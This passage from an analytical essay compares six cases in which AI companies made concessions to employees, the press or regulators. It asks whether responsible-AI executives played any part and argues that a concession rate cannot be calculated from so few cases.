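No published account mentions any role in the pledges for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's head of safety. Amodei has stayed in charge of the subject himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law and still describes a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

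### Officers, employees and regulators

By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has weaker responsibility structures. In January 2026 it limited image editing by its chatbot Grok after regulators intervened. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The index grades companies on safety in general, so it is weak evidence about any one officer, but xAI clearly did not need a good safety record to make a concession. Regulators can fine a company or block its product, and managers worry about that whether or not a colleague warns them.

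| Case | Main pressure | Time to the concession | Announced by | Responsibility executive's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Employees, press | About three months from exposure | Head of the cloud business | None |
| OpenAI exit terms, 2024 | Press, employees | About a week from exposure | Altman and other executives | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 | Press, campaigners | About three months from first release | Not clear | None |
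| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Press, rights groups, employees | Seven weeks from exposure | Smith | Smith co-leads the Responsible AI Council |
| Evaluator pledges, 2026 | Employees, Hugging Face attack | Six weeks from the employees' statement | Amodei and Altman | DeepMind's head of AI safety signed the statement |
| Grok image editing, 2026 | Regulators | Within weeks | xAI | None known |

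These concessions do not correlate with whether a company has a responsible AI executive. Google gave up a contract in 2018, when it had no formal review process, and gave its critics very little in 2025, when it had two councils and a published safety framework. Likewise, SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, signed the White House accord. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer but is not among the signatories NPR lists, though it may not have been invited.

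The chief executive, the president or the head of the business concerned usually announced the concession, because only someone at that level could grant what the critics wanted. A responsibility executive would have had to persuade one of these people, and such conversations rarely become public. The blank entries in the table therefore mean only that nobody has documented an officer's influence, and some officers may have had some. Several of the demands also concerned customers or employment contracts, which few safety officers control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews major contracts, might have had a say in a case like Maven.

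Employee pressure explains more of the concessions. It was prominent in the Maven case and before the evaluator pledges, and it helped keep OpenAI's exit terms in the news. AI developers depend on a few thousand specialists who can easily find work elsewhere, so a resignation hurts them more than a memo from the safety team does. The threat of legal action seems to have mattered most for xAI. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its agreements with evaluators, but the negotiations had begun at least a month earlier, so the lawsuit can explain at most the timing.

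Press exposure appears in every case, but that is partly because reporters are how the public learns of such disputes.

### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it. The reviewers who had applied the promise had no visible way to save it, because it was only a line in a policy that senior executives could rewrite. The Maven contract, which had already lapsed, would have been harder to revive.

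In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Google nevertheless signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with the 2018 employee revolt and finds that employees' leverage now appears limited.

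Google had more people working on responsible AI in 2026 than in 2018, but it was less willing to give way. The difference in signatures may be enough to explain this, since the first protest had about twenty times as many from one company as the February letter had from two. But the political climate had also changed, and rivals were competing for the same military customers. Pressure from employees won the original concession, which lasted only as long as managers thought the pressure might return.

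### Why six cases cannot give a rate

Calculating a concession rate requires a count of all demands, including those that companies refused or ignored, and nobody has that count for AI companies. The rate would be 15% if they received 40 serious demands over these eight years and granted only these six, but 1.5% if they received 400. Demands that companies settled quietly would raise the rate.

The answer also depends on what counts as granting a demand. Microsoft acted on The Guardian's reporting but refused most of what Human Rights Watch wanted. Altman's pledge was a large concession in September but a much smaller one by November. All six cases are successes if any change by the company counts, but hardly any would be if the company had to grant everything its critics asked for. The assessment of the Maven case would also differ between 2019 and 2026.

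Sending every developer the same request would avoid some of these problems. A timetable for safety reports would be a good thing to request, because the leading developers all release models several times a year and anyone can compare the dates. Researchers could record which executive answers and check a year later whether the reports were coming out sooner.
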